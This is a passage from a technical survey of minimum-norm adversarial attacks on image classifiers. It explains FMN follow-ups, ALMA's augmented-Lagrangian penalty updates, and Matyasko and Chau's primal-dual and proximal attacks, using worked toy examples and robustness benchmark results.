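These give sixteen combinations, each with its own numerical settings, such as the initial step size and momentum. For each model and combination, the search algorithm CFO proposed settings, and the scheduler ASHA stopped unpromising trials early. The search used 100 CIFAR-10 images and selected the settings with the smallest median ℓ∞ perturbation.

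On nine robust models from RobustBench, the choice of loss mattered far more than anything else. At an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, configurations using the logit difference left an average robust accuracy of 64% to 68%, while those using cross-entropy left 83% to 96%. The worst configuration would therefore have made these models seem almost unbreakable. The best logit-difference configuration used Adam and cut the step size when progress stalled.

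The initial learning rates found by the search are again very large, between 4 and 10. Adam divides each entry's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every entry moves by roughly the learning rate. Steps this large can send every pixel far beyond the limit, and the projection then brings it back. Pintor and colleagues had got much the same behaviour by trying steps of up to 1,000.

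The best configuration's average of 64% equals AutoAttack's average on the same models, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. AutoAttack's published figures include images that a model gets wrong without any attack. In the 100-image sample used here, two of the models kept 100% robust accuracy under some cross-entropy configurations, so they must have labelled every image correctly before the attack. The sample is also small enough that the standard error for a single model is about five points. Floris and colleagues then ran two configurations on 1,000 other images and described the results as comparable with AutoAttack's.

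Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) developed this into a full paper, *HO-FMN*, first released in July 2024. They re-evaluated 12 robust models and report that *HO-FMN* finds smaller perturbations without additional tuning. The search is itself a form of tuning, however, so a fair comparison of compute would have to include it, at least for somebody who wants to test one model once.

### Follow-ups in 2026

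Two papers from 2026 reuse parts of FMN. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines FMN's changing limit with the δ-step of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. Pintor and Biggio, from the original FMN team, are among its authors. The resulting attack, APGDmin, estimates the first limit from the gradient. After a success it shrinks the limit towards the best perturbation size found so far, and after a failure it expands the limit. Unlike FMN, it scales its step length with the limit, which keeps the step in proportion to the perturbation. At set checkpoints it also halves the step and restarts from the best adversarial example so far.

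They then built sets of attacks for each norm with a program that kept adding whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, brought the most improvement per query across 17 robust models. A query here is either a forward or a backward pass, so 1,000 queries are 500 iterations. With 12,000 queries to spend in total, the program divided them as follows:

| Norm | FMN | APGDmin | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
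| ℓ0 | 300 | – | 11,700 |
| ℓ1 | 300 | 9,000 | 2,700 |
| ℓ2 | 0 | 2,900 | 9,100 |
| ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 7,500 | 3,500 |

FMN's way of adapting the norm limit therefore did very well in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but mostly in combination with APGD's steps. FMN itself received a full run only in ℓ∞. In ℓ0, most of the queries went to σ-zero, an attack designed for sparse perturbations. A small share of the queries does not necessarily mean that an attack is weak, since the program skips an attack that only repeats what another has already found. FMN also ran with its default settings, not with settings found by the search in *HO-FMN*.

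Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, changed only FMN's projection. An ℓ1 attack tends to make large changes to a few pixels, and they wanted to know whether it would still work if no entry could change by more than a cap c. They replaced the projection with one onto perturbations that meet the ℓ1 limit, the cap and the box constraint together. The new projection still moves all entries towards zero by the same amount, which it finds by bisection, but it also clips each entry at the cap or the edge of the box.

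On the toy classifier, the smallest adversarial ℓ1 perturbation is (0, 0.25). If the second input can change by at most 0.2, clipping this perturbation after the search gives (0, 0.2), and the classifier is correct again. An attack that applies the limit during the search can change the first input as well and find the adversarial perturbation (0.067, 0.2), whose ℓ1 norm is 0.267 instead of 0.25.

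Shirian and colleagues tested six ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With caps between 2/255 and 16/255, depending on the model, FMN kept 96% to 99% of its original success rate within the same ℓ1 budget. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a cap of 16/255 lowered its success rate from 96.0% to 92.3% and the median largest change by 73%. Across FMN and the two other attacks tested, enforcing the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished perturbation.

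## 2020–2021: learning the penalty weight with an augmented Lagrangian

DDN, FAB and FMN are fast because each exploits the geometry of particular norms. DDN rescales a vector to a given length, FAB uses dual norms, and FMN needs a projection for each norm. Carlini and Wagner's attack needs only the gradient of the distance, which makes it easier to adapt to other distances, but it spends most of its computation looking for the penalty weight C. In November 2020, three months before FMN appeared, Rony and colleagues released ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), which keeps the penalty and learns its weight within a single run. An August 2021 revision added FMN to the comparisons, and the paper appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV that October.

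### Correcting the price after each attempt

In the toy example with margin 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, the right penalty weight for the squared ℓ2 length is the Lagrange multiplier, 0.08. Carlini and Wagner look for it by binary search, which uses only whether a trial value led to an adversarial example. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from the late 1960s, also uses how far the result was from the boundary. It minimises

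D(x + δ, x) + P(g, ρ, μ),

where D is the distance, g is a constraint value that must not be positive (such as the margin), μ is the current estimate of the multiplier, and ρ sets how sharply the penalty P rises when the constraint is violated. The classic choice of P, named PHR after Powell, Hestenes and Rockafellar, is

P(g, ρ, μ) = ( max(0, μ + ρg)² − μ² ) / 2ρ.

When μ + ρg is positive, this equals μg + ½ρg². *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which uses the method to find one perturbation that works on many inputs, explains that the ordinary Lagrangian has only the linear term and the quadratic penalty method has only the squared one.

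After each minimisation, the method replaces μ with P′(g), the derivative of the penalty with respect to the constraint value. For PHR, this is max(0, μ + ρg). At a minimum, the gradient of D and P′(g) times the gradient of g sum to zero. The Lagrange multiplier must satisfy the same condition on the boundary, so P′(g) is the natural next estimate.

On the toy classifier, with ρ = 1 and a first guess of μ = 1, three rounds give:

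| Round | μ before | Length of the minimiser | Margin there | μ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.370 | −0.852 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.213 | −0.063 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.201 | −0.005 | 0.080 |

Each round divides the error in μ by 13.5, so the third perturbation is within 0.5% of the true minimum even though the first guess was more than twelve times too high.

With the squared term alone (μ fixed at zero), the minimum always stays on the correctly classified side of the boundary, and ρ would have to rise to about 17 to bring it as close as the third round did. A ρ that large also makes the minimisation harder, because the objective then curves more than 200 times as sharply towards the boundary as along it, compared with 13.5 times at ρ = 1. Gradient descent must take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in the first direction, so it makes little progress in the second.

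The side from which the search approaches also matters. Starting from μ = 0 instead of 1, the same three rounds would end at a length of 0.1999, where the classifier still classifies the image correctly. That result is within an optimiser's tolerance, but it is not an adversarial example. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* deals with this by requiring the classifier's score to be about 10⁻⁴ below zero. ALMA, like DDN and FMN, keeps the closest image that fooled the classifier at any point in the run.

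### Why the textbook version was too slow

Birgin, Castillo and Martínez (2004), in *Numerical comparison of Augmented Lagrangian algorithms for nonconvex problems*, set out the general algorithm that ALMA modifies. Each outer iteration has three parts:

1. Minimise the distance plus the penalty, with μ and ρ fixed, until the gradient is small enough.
2. Set μ to P′(g), and limit it to a fixed range of positive values before using it again.
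3. Keep ρ if both the constraint violation and the product of g and μ have shrunk by a set factor since the last outer iteration. Otherwise multiply ρ by a number greater than 1.

The product in the third part should go to zero because, at a solution, either the point is on the boundary or the constraint's multiplier is zero. They proved that any point the algorithm converges to either satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum or is degenerate, meaning roughly that no small move from it would reduce the constraint violations. The guarantee covers only local solutions, so an attack could still end at a poor one.

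Running a minimisation in each outer iteration would make an attack slow. Birgin and colleagues allowed up to 12 outer iterations in their tests, and Carlini and Wagner's optimiser usually needed about 1,000 steps to get near its final result for one penalty weight. At that rate, 12 minimisations would take about 12,000 gradient computations per image, compared with a few hundred for DDN.

ALMA therefore updates μ after every gradient step on the perturbation, instead of finishing the inner minimisation first. The update adds almost no computation, because P′ is simple arithmetic on a number that the forward pass has already produced. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, as in DDN and FMN, and a run of 1,000 iterations can correct the weight about 1,000 times.

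The proof no longer applies, since it assumes that each inner minimisation ends near a stationary point. *On the global convergence of a general class of augmented Lagrangian methods* (Birgin, Haeser and colleagues, 2024) later extended the theory to methods that put no limits on the multiplier, but ALMA relaxes a different assumption, so the support for it is experimental.

### A constraint that ignores the scale of the logits

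Because the multiplier for a margin constraint depends on the scale of the logits, a starting value of μ that suits one network may be far off for another. ALMA avoids this by adapting the scale-free ratio that Croce and Hein had introduced for the APGD-DLR attack, with the sign reversed so that it works as a constraint. Write f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest logits. Then

DLR⁺ = ( f_y − max over k ≠ y of f_k ) / ( f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎ ).

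The numerator is the margin, and any common scale factor in the logits cancels out. For a correctly classified image, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, reaching 1 when the second- and third-highest logits are tied. It is defined only for three or more classes.

In the toy classifier with the third class from the FAB example, the third class's logit is 1 − 4.5δ₂ below that of the true class. At the original input, the logits of both other classes are 1 below the true class's, so DLR⁺ is 1. At δ = (0.06, 0.08), halfway to the boundary, they are 0.5 and 0.64 below, so DLR⁺ is 0.5/0.64 ≈ 0.78. DLR⁺ reaches zero exactly where the margin does.

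Because the constraint starts within such a narrow range, μ = ρ = 1 is a reasonable starting point for every network. The right multiplier still varies from image to image, so ALMA has to learn it during the run. It depends on the distance to the boundary, the distance measure and the gap to the third class. In the toy example with squared ℓ2 length, the multiplier falls from 0.08 for the margin to 0.0224 for DLR⁺, because the third class is 0.28 behind at the nearest boundary point.

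### The penalty P₂

ALMA replaces PHR with another penalty function from the comparison by Birgin and colleagues, which they call P₂. With d for the value of DLR⁺, it is

P₂(d, ρ, μ) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 when d ≥ 0,

P₂(d, ρ, μ) = μd / (1 − ρd) when d ≤ 0.

Its derivative is μ + 2μρd + ½ρ²d² on the correctly classified side and μ/(1 − ρd)² on the adversarial side. At d = 0, the derivative equals μ, so a search that has reached the boundary with the right multiplier keeps that multiplier.

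The two penalties differ most once the image is well past the boundary. PHR becomes flat as soon as μ + ρd falls to zero, and the multiplier also drops to zero. The derivative of P₂ shrinks but stays positive. If μ has become very small and the classifier is right again, the term ½ρ²d² in this derivative quickly raises μ because it does not depend on μ. With d = 1 and ρ = 1, even a multiplier of one millionth gives a derivative of about 0.5. P₂ also has a continuous second derivative, unlike PHR.

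Neither property gave P₂ an advantage over PHR when Birgin and colleagues tested 65 augmented Lagrangian methods on 173 standard optimisation problems. PHR solved the most problems, 80.9%, and P₂ tied with one other method for second at 80.4%. PHR was the fastest method on 16.8% of the problems, and P₂ on only 4.6%. On the full set of 194 problems, PHR solved 82.0% and P₂ 77.8%.

Those problems were very different from attacks, however. In the full set, half had five variables or fewer, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Birgin and colleagues also ran each inner minimisation to completion with a method that uses second derivatives. Their results make P₂ a reasonable candidate, but they are only weak evidence of which penalty works better when μ changes after every gradient step.

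### Averaging the multiplier

Frequent updates make μ unstable, because a single gradient step can carry the image from one side of the boundary to the other. Oscillation is a known problem in this area. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, note that training neural networks under constraints with the ordinary Lagrangian often leads to it, and that the augmented version helps. ALMA adds a moving average on top:

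μ ← a·μ + (1 − a)·P₂′(d, ρ, μ).

The averaging coefficient a is the share of the old value that survives each update. Starting from μ = ρ = 1, one update gives the following:

| Constraint value d | P₂′ | New μ with a = 0.5 | New μ with a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 1.563 | 1.113 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.444 | 0.722 | 0.944 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.925 |

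The first row is the toy classifier at its original input. For d = 1, the derivative is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and averaging this with the old μ gives 2.25. In the fourth row, the image is adversarial, so the derivative is 1/1.5², or 0.444, and μ falls to 0.722. The penalty weight therefore rises while the classifier is right and falls once it is wrong. As the weight falls, the distance term gains influence and pulls the image back towards the original.

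Suppose the search jumps across the boundary, with d = 0.5 at one iteration and −0.5 at the next. Without averaging, μ would rise from 1 to 2.125 and then drop to 0.944. With a = 0.9, μ would go from 1 to 1.113 and then to 1.051, so the objective hardly changes between steps.

Rony and colleagues illustrated the effect on a single image, for which ALMA found a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it, 20% less. One image isn't enough to estimate the average gain, but averaging plausibly helps, because every sudden change in μ gives the optimiser a different function to minimise.

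Averaging also slows the correction of a bad starting value. If d stayed at −0.5, μ would need 8 updates to fall from 1 to below 0.08 with a = 0.5, and 45 updates with a = 0.9. Those 45 updates take up less than 5% of a 1,000-iteration run but almost half of a 100-iteration run.

### When to raise ρ

The textbook rule for ρ compares successive completed minimisations. ALMA does not run any minimisation to completion, and single steps are too noisy to judge, so it checks progress at regular intervals of several iterations. It multiplies ρ by a fixed factor only if, since the last check, the search has found no adversarial example and DLR⁺ has not fallen by a set fraction.

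The required drop in the violation has to be much smaller than in the textbook method. In the settings that worked best for P₂, Birgin and colleagues raised ρ tenfold unless the violation had fallen to a tenth of its previous value. A few gradient steps will rarely achieve that, so ρ would soon become very large.

Raising ρ also makes μ grow faster. With d = 1 and μ = 1, the derivative is 3.5 for ρ = 1 but 71 for ρ = 10. If the attack keeps failing on an image, the penalty grows until misclassification outweighs distance, and the attack moves further from the original. Once ALMA finds adversarial examples regularly, ρ stops rising and ALMA makes fine adjustments through μ alone.

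### Choosing the steps

A learning rate that works for one distance measure can be useless for another. For example, changing every entry of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.001 gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of about 151 but an ℓ2 norm of about 0.39. ALMA sets the learning rate separately for each image so that the first step produces a chosen distance from the original, using the measure the attack is minimising. The user then chooses a plausible starting distance, which is easier than guessing a learning rate.

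The learning rate stays at that level until the attack finds its first adversarial example, then falls exponentially over the rest of the run. If the attack first succeeds at iteration 20 of 1,000, it has a long time to refine the result gradually. If it first succeeds at iteration 600, it has searched with its full step size until then, whereas a fixed schedule, such as DDN's cosine decay, would already have reduced the steps considerably.

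ALMA updates the image using RMSProp with momentum. With plain gradient descent, a tenfold rise in μ would make the penalty's part of the step ten times as long. RMSProp compensates for such a change after a few iterations because, like Adam, it divides each entry's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Momentum adds a share of the previous steps to each new one, which smooths out zigzags across the boundary. After each step, ALMA clips the image to the box.

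### Distances other than norms

None of these operations uses the formula for the distance D. ALMA only has to evaluate D and compute its gradient, so the rest of the algorithm stays the same when D changes. DDN would need a way to rescale a perturbation to an exact distance, and FMN would need a way to find the nearest image within a given distance. For most measures of visual similarity, finding that image is itself a difficult optimisation problem.

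Rony and colleagues used this freedom for two distances meant to reflect human vision better than the ℓp norms do. The first, CIEDE2000, is a standard formula for the difference between two colours. It separates each colour into lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue, then weights the differences by how noticeable they are. The same difference in chroma counts for less between vivid colours than between greyish ones. The formula gives one number per pixel, and an attack has to combine these into a single distance for the image. Minimising this distance shifts the perturbation to places where people are less likely to notice a change in colour, even if the pixel values there change more.

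The second is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations at several layers, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Two images at the same ℓ2 distance from the original can have very different LPIPS distances, for example if one is slightly brighter and the other has added noise.

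LPIPS adds computation to each iteration, because its gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through a second network. The usual counts of passes through the classifier do not include these passes. It is also unclear whether a small LPIPS distance still means that people see little difference after an attack has minimised it directly. LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and an optimiser may find changes that barely affect the LPIPS distance but that a person would notice.

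ALMA requires D to be differentiable, which excludes ℓ0, a norm that FMN covers. The ℓ∞ norm is as difficult an objective for ALMA as it was for Carlini and Wagner, because learning μ does not improve its gradient. Rony's thesis, *Optimization Problems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), therefore limits its claim to "many smooth discrepancy measures" and presents ALMA as a starting point for designing attacks for new distances. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2023) applied ALMA's treatment of the constraint to image segmentation and combined it with a different way of handling the ℓ∞ norm.

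### The experiments

Rony and colleagues tested ALMA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with several models for each. The CIFAR-10 models came from RobustBench, and the ImageNet images were 1,000 chosen at random from the validation set. The researchers published the remaining models, the selected images and the scripts for every attack. The code for ALMA is in their separate collection, adversarial-library.

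With 1,000 steps, ALMA fooled the classifier on 100% of images in nearly all of the tests. The rule for ρ probably explains much of this, since the penalty keeps growing while the attack has found no adversarial example and is making no progress. The paper describes the perturbations as consistently competitive with those of the best other attacks, with similar or less computation.

ImageNet under ℓ1 was a clear exception. FMN's median perturbation there was 7.58, 37% smaller than ALMA's 12.10, although FMN succeeded on only 93.9% of images.

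The ℓ1 norm may be the reason. Its gradient has the same size for an entry that has changed by 0.1 as for one that has changed by 0.00001, so gradient steps tend to move small entries back and forth across zero without setting them to exactly zero. FMN's projection does set them to zero. The two medians differ by 4.52, which is only 0.00003 per entry when spread over 150,528 entries, or less than a hundredth of one level in an 8-bit image. Tiny leftover changes across the whole image would be enough to produce this gap.

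ALMA does better in ℓ2, where the gradient shrinks along with the perturbation. Cinà and colleagues later tested it on two models in AttackBench. It succeeded on every image and scored 98.9 and 98.4 out of 100 for tightness, slightly ahead of DDN and FMN, with about the same number of passes and running time.

### Reading the median together with the success rate

The ImageNet result shows why neither figure is enough alone. A minimum-norm attack has no size limit, and there is always some image that the classifier labels differently, so a failure means the search went wrong. The median may hide such failures because it depends only on the middle of the distribution, so an attack can fail on the hardest images without worsening its median.

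In a hypothetical set of five images, the true minimum distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. Attack A always succeeds, but its perturbations are 20% larger than the minimum. Attack B finds the exact minimum for the first three images and fails on the other two.

| | True values | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | – | 100% | 60% |
| Median, failures left out | 3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Median, failures counted as infinite | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
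| Robust accuracy at size 3 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at size 5 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Attack B has the better median under either convention. Leaving out the failures puts its median below the true one, because only the easier images remain. Its robust accuracy is exact at size 3 but twice the true value at size 5, and it stays at 40% however large the permitted perturbation. Attack A's robust accuracy is wrong at size 3 and correct at size 5. If Attack B had failed on one more image, its median would have been 1.5 under the first convention and infinite under the second.

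The success rate can mislead in the opposite direction. An attack that always returned a plain grey image would succeed on nearly every image, but its perturbations would reveal almost nothing about the classifier.

FMN's failures on ImageNet are too few to account for its lower median. Even if its median of 7.58 excluded those failures, FMN would still have broken about 47% of all the images with perturbations no larger than that, while ALMA needed a size of 12.10 to break half of them. FMN is therefore the better choice for estimating robust accuracy at small ℓ1 sizes. At large sizes, FMN's estimate cannot fall below 6.1%, the share of images on which it failed, whereas ALMA's can. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller perturbation for each image gives an estimate at least as tight as either attack's at every size.

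## 2021: primal-dual attacks and proximal steps for non-smooth norms

ALMA adjusts the penalty weight within a single run, but it needs the gradient of the distance, so it does not suit every norm. In June 2021, Matyasko and Chau released two attacks that also adjust the weight at every iteration. Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) suits smooth norms such as ℓ2. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) replaces the gradient of the norm with a small exact calculation called the proximal step, and works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Both are called primal-dual because, in optimisation theory, the perturbation is the primal variable and the penalty weight is the dual variable.

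### Two players with different objectives

The starting point is the Lagrangian

‖δ‖ + λ · I(x + δ),

where I is 1 while the classifier still labels the image correctly and 0 once it errs. (The PDPGD paper prints the indicator the other way round, but its description of the algorithm only makes sense with this version.) Minimising over δ while maximising over λ amounts to a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to make the expression small, and the other changes the weight to make it large. As long as the classifier is right, a larger λ makes the expression larger, so the weight grows until fooling the classifier is worth the extra distance.

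The δ-player can't work with I directly. The indicator is flat on both sides of the decision boundary, so its gradient gives no direction. Matyasko and Chau therefore give this player the logistic loss, log(1 + eᵐ), which falls smoothly as the margin m falls. The λ-player needs no substitute, because the derivative of λ · I with respect to λ is just I, and the attack can read that off the prediction. The idea comes from Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, who called the result a proxy-Lagrangian. For an attack, the two objectives are:

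- The δ-player minimises λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + eᵐ).
- The λ-player maximises λ₂ · I(x + δ).

Both weights are positive and add up to 1. Their ratio C = λ₂/λ₁ corresponds to Carlini and Wagner's penalty weight.

If the λ-player also used the logistic loss, it would keep raising the weight forever, because that loss is positive on both sides of the boundary. Cotter and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained a model to predict high incomes from census data. They required the model to recognise high earners in each of four groups at no less than 95% of the overall rate. When both players used the surrogate, the test error was 15.5%, and one group's rate reached 111% of the overall rate, far above the required 95%. When the λ-player used the true constraint instead, the error fell to 14.2%, the same as without any constraint, and the lowest group rate was 94.4% of the overall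 rate.

As the attack's formula is written, the 0/1 indicator makes the λ-player's objective zero for every weight once the classifier errs, so the player has no reason to lower the weight again. Matyasko and Chau say that the attack can reduce the weight after a success, but this requires the constraint value to be negative there, for example −1 instead of 0.

The toy classifier with margin 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ shows why the weight must be able to decrease. The table gives the perturbation that minimises ‖δ‖₂ + C log(1 + eᵐ) for each value of C.

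| Weight C | Length of the minimiser | Margin there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.477 | −1.39 |

The right weight on the logistic loss is 0.4, twice the multiplier of 0.2 for the margin, because the loss has a slope of ½ at the boundary. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's penalty, the logistic loss keeps falling past the boundary, so too large a weight makes the perturbation longer than necessary.

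### One iteration of PDGD

PDGD repeats four operations:

1. Run the network forward and backward at x + δ to get the prediction and the gradient of the logistic loss.
2. Take an Adam step on the δ-player's objective, then clip the image to the box.
3. Raise λ₂ if the classifier was right or lower it if the classifier erred, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Keep the new perturbation if it fools the classifier and is the smallest so far.

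Each update multiplies the weight C by a positive factor, which keeps it positive. Matyasko and Chau started C at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1 and smoothed it with a moving average. Ignoring the smoothing, each failure raises C by about 10.5%, so C takes 14 iterations to grow from 0.1 to 0.4 and about 46 to reach 10. They acknowledge that the attack starts slowly and suggest using a different initial weight. ALMA can correct a bad weight faster because its update depends on how far the image is from the boundary, while PDGD's depends only on which side the image is on.

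### What the convex theory guarantees

A convex problem with an ordinary Lagrangian has a Nash equilibrium under mild conditions. This is a pair (δ, λ) where neither player can gain by changing only its own variable, and its δ solves the constrained problem. The guarantee doesn't apply to PDGD, because its players optimise different functions and a deep network's loss is not convex in the input.

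When the two players use different functions, the game is no longer zero-sum, and no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in such games generally. Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker solution, a Φ-correlated equilibrium, and Matyasko and Chau cite their result. This equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs (δ, λ) where the δ-player could gain almost nothing by replacing all its choices with a single fixed δ, and the λ-player almost nothing by following any rule that swaps each of its actions for another. A longer paper on the same method, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), calls this a semi-coarse-correlated equilibrium.

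The theorem behind it requires a surrogate that is never smaller than the true constraint. If an iterate is drawn at random, with probability proportional to its λ₁, that iterate approximately satisfies the true constraint on average. Its expected objective is almost as good as that of the best point satisfying the surrogate constraint.

This guarantees little for an attack. The logistic loss is about 0.69 at the boundary, which is below the indicator's value of 1. It also never reaches zero, so no perturbation could satisfy it as a constraint. Rescaling and shifting the loss can fix both problems. If the true constraint is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an error, then 2 log₂(1 + eᵐ) − 1 is a valid surrogate, but it is satisfied only at margins of −0.88 or lower. On the toy classifier, the smallest perturbation that reaches such a margin has length 0.376, almost twice the true minimum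 of 0.2. So even with a straight boundary, the theorem would guarantee only a result about as good as 0.376.

Convexity is the bigger obstacle, because the convergence proof for gradient steps assumes that the objective and the surrogate are convex. For other problems, Cotter and colleagues assume an oracle that minimises any weighted combination of the objective and constraints to within a fixed error. Such an oracle for a deep network could already solve each of Carlini and Wagner's penalised problems almost exactly. In practice, Cotter and colleagues recommend "pretending that the problem is convex" and using gradient descent, which they say has no guarantees on a non-convex problem.

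They also give an example where the ordinary Lagrangian fails. The objective is dome-shaped over a rectangle, and the permitted points form a triangle inside it. The lowest point of the Lagrangian is always at a corner of the rectangle, and no corner is permitted, so the weights can change forever without the minimiser reaching a permitted point. An attack can tolerate some of this behaviour because it keeps the best adversarial example from the whole run and doesn't need the search to converge. Only experiments can show whether that example is close to the true minimum.

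### The proximal step

PDGD follows the gradient of the norm, so it has the same problems as ALMA with ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and it does not work for ℓ0. Convex theory gives a rough idea of how much kinks in a function, such as those in the ℓ1 norm, slow convergence. After T iterations, gradient descent has an error of order 1/T on a smooth function, but 1/√T on one with kinks. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many iterations on the smooth function and a hundred times as many on the one with kinks.

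PDPGD uses the gradient of the loss only and deals with the norm exactly. For a function h and a positive number τ, the proximal operator is

prox_τh(v) = the point u that minimises τ·h(u) + ½‖u − v‖₂².

The proximal step moves v to a point where h is smaller, but penalizes the distance moved. A larger τ gives more weight to reducing h.

The operator appears naturally when one approximates the loss but leaves the norm alone. Let L be the logistic loss, t the step size and δ the current perturbation. The δ-player's objective, divided by λ₂, is L + ‖u‖/C. PDPGD replaces L near δ with a simple quadratic function, so that the quantity to minimise over u becomes

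‖u‖/C + L(δ) + ∇L·(u − δ) + ‖u − δ‖₂²/(2t).

Completing the square turns the last two terms into ‖u − (δ − t∇L)‖₂²/(2t) plus a constant. After dropping the constants and multiplying by t, what remains is

(t/C)·‖u‖ + ½‖u − (δ − t∇L)‖₂².

This is the definition of the proximal operator at the point δ − t∇L, with τ = t/C. Each iteration therefore takes a gradient step on the loss, applies the operator and clips the image to the box. A larger penalty weight C makes τ smaller, so the operator shrinks the perturbation less.

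### Operators for four norms

For ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the operator follows from a general identity, the Moreau decomposition. It states that for any norm,

prox_τ‖·‖(v) = v − τ · Π(v/τ),

where Π is the projection onto the unit ball of the dual norm. Under ℓ2, the dual ball is the ordinary Euclidean one, and the formula shortens the whole vector by τ. Under ℓ1, the dual ball is the ℓ∞ ball, so Π clips each entry, and subtracting the clipped values moves every entry towards zero by τ. This is known as soft-thresholding. Under ℓ∞, the dual ball is the ℓ1 ball.

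| Norm | Proximal operator | (0.6, 0.8) with τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | max(1 − τ/‖v‖₂, 0) · v | (0.42, 0.56) |
| ℓ1 | sign(vᵢ) · max(\|vᵢ\| − τ, 0) for each entry | (0.3, 0.5) |
| ℓ∞ | v − τ · (projection of v/τ onto the unit ℓ1 ball) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| ℓ0 | Keep vᵢ if \|vᵢ\| > √(2τ), otherwise set it to 0 | (0, 0.8) |

For the ℓ∞ row, v/τ is (2, 2.667). Projecting it onto the ℓ1 ball gives (0.167, 0.833), and multiplying by 0.3 gives (0.05, 0.25), which the operator subtracts from v. This lowers the largest entries to a common ceiling, with reductions that add up to τ. Because the operator lowers them together, it avoids the back-and-forth between entries that made Carlini and Wagner's gradient descent fail on ℓ∞.

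The ℓ0 norm is not convex, but its proximal operator is still easy to find because each entry can be handled separately. Keeping an entry adds τ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds ½vᵢ². With τ = 0.3, the operator zeroes an entry of 0.6, since that adds only 0.18, and keeps an entry of 0.8, since zeroing it would add 0.32.

The ℓ1 step also leaves the solution unchanged. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation of the toy input is (0, 0.25), where the gradient of the logistic loss is (−1.5, −2). With C = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient step moves it to (0.15, 0.45), and soft-thresholding by 0.2 returns it to exactly (0, 0.25). An ordinary gradient step on the whole objective would leave the first entry at zero only if it started at exactly zero. From 0.001, the entry would move to −0.049 and then to about 0.31.

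FMN's ℓ1 projection also applies soft-thresholding, but FMN's current norm limit sets the threshold, whereas PDPGD's threshold depends on the penalty weight.

### Counting pixels instead of colour channels

A colour image has three entries per pixel, and changing all three still changes only one pixel. Matyasko and Chau therefore also define a grouped ℓ0 norm, which counts the pixels with at least one changed channel. Their operator resets the whole pixel if the largest change in any channel is below √(2τ), and otherwise keeps the changes to all three channels.

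This rule approximates the exact proximal operator. Resetting a pixel adds half the sum of its three squared changes to the proximal objective, so the exact operator would compare that sum with 2τ. With τ = 0.3, it would keep a pixel whose channels have all changed by 0.6, because the sum is 1.08 and the threshold is 0.6. PDPGD's rule resets that pixel because no single change exceeds 0.775. It therefore favours pixels with one strongly changed channel over pixels with three moderate changes. The paper also evaluates three substitutes for ℓ0 that promote sparsity and have simple proximal operators: ℓ1 and the fractional norms ℓ½ and ℓ⅔.

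The proximal operators take O(d) time for ℓ1 and ℓ0 and O(d log d) time for ℓ∞, where d is the number of entries. *Adversarial Library*, which also contains ALMA's code, implements PDGD for ℓ2 and PDPGD for all four norms.

### An earlier proximal attack

PDPGD was not the first attack to use these operators. Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, had combined them with a logarithmic barrier. They extended *The LogBarrier adversarial attack* (2019), which needed a differentiable distance. The proximal log-barrier attack minimises

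D(x + δ, x) − λ log(−m(x + δ)).

The logarithm is defined only while the margin is negative, and the barrier term grows without limit as the image approaches the boundary from the adversarial side. The attack therefore needs a starting image that the classifier already gets wrong. Pooladian and colleagues produced one by adding large random noise. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the barrier term, applies the proximal operator of the distance and clips the result to the box. If the new image is no longer adversarial, the attack moves it straight back toward the previous image until it is adversarial again.

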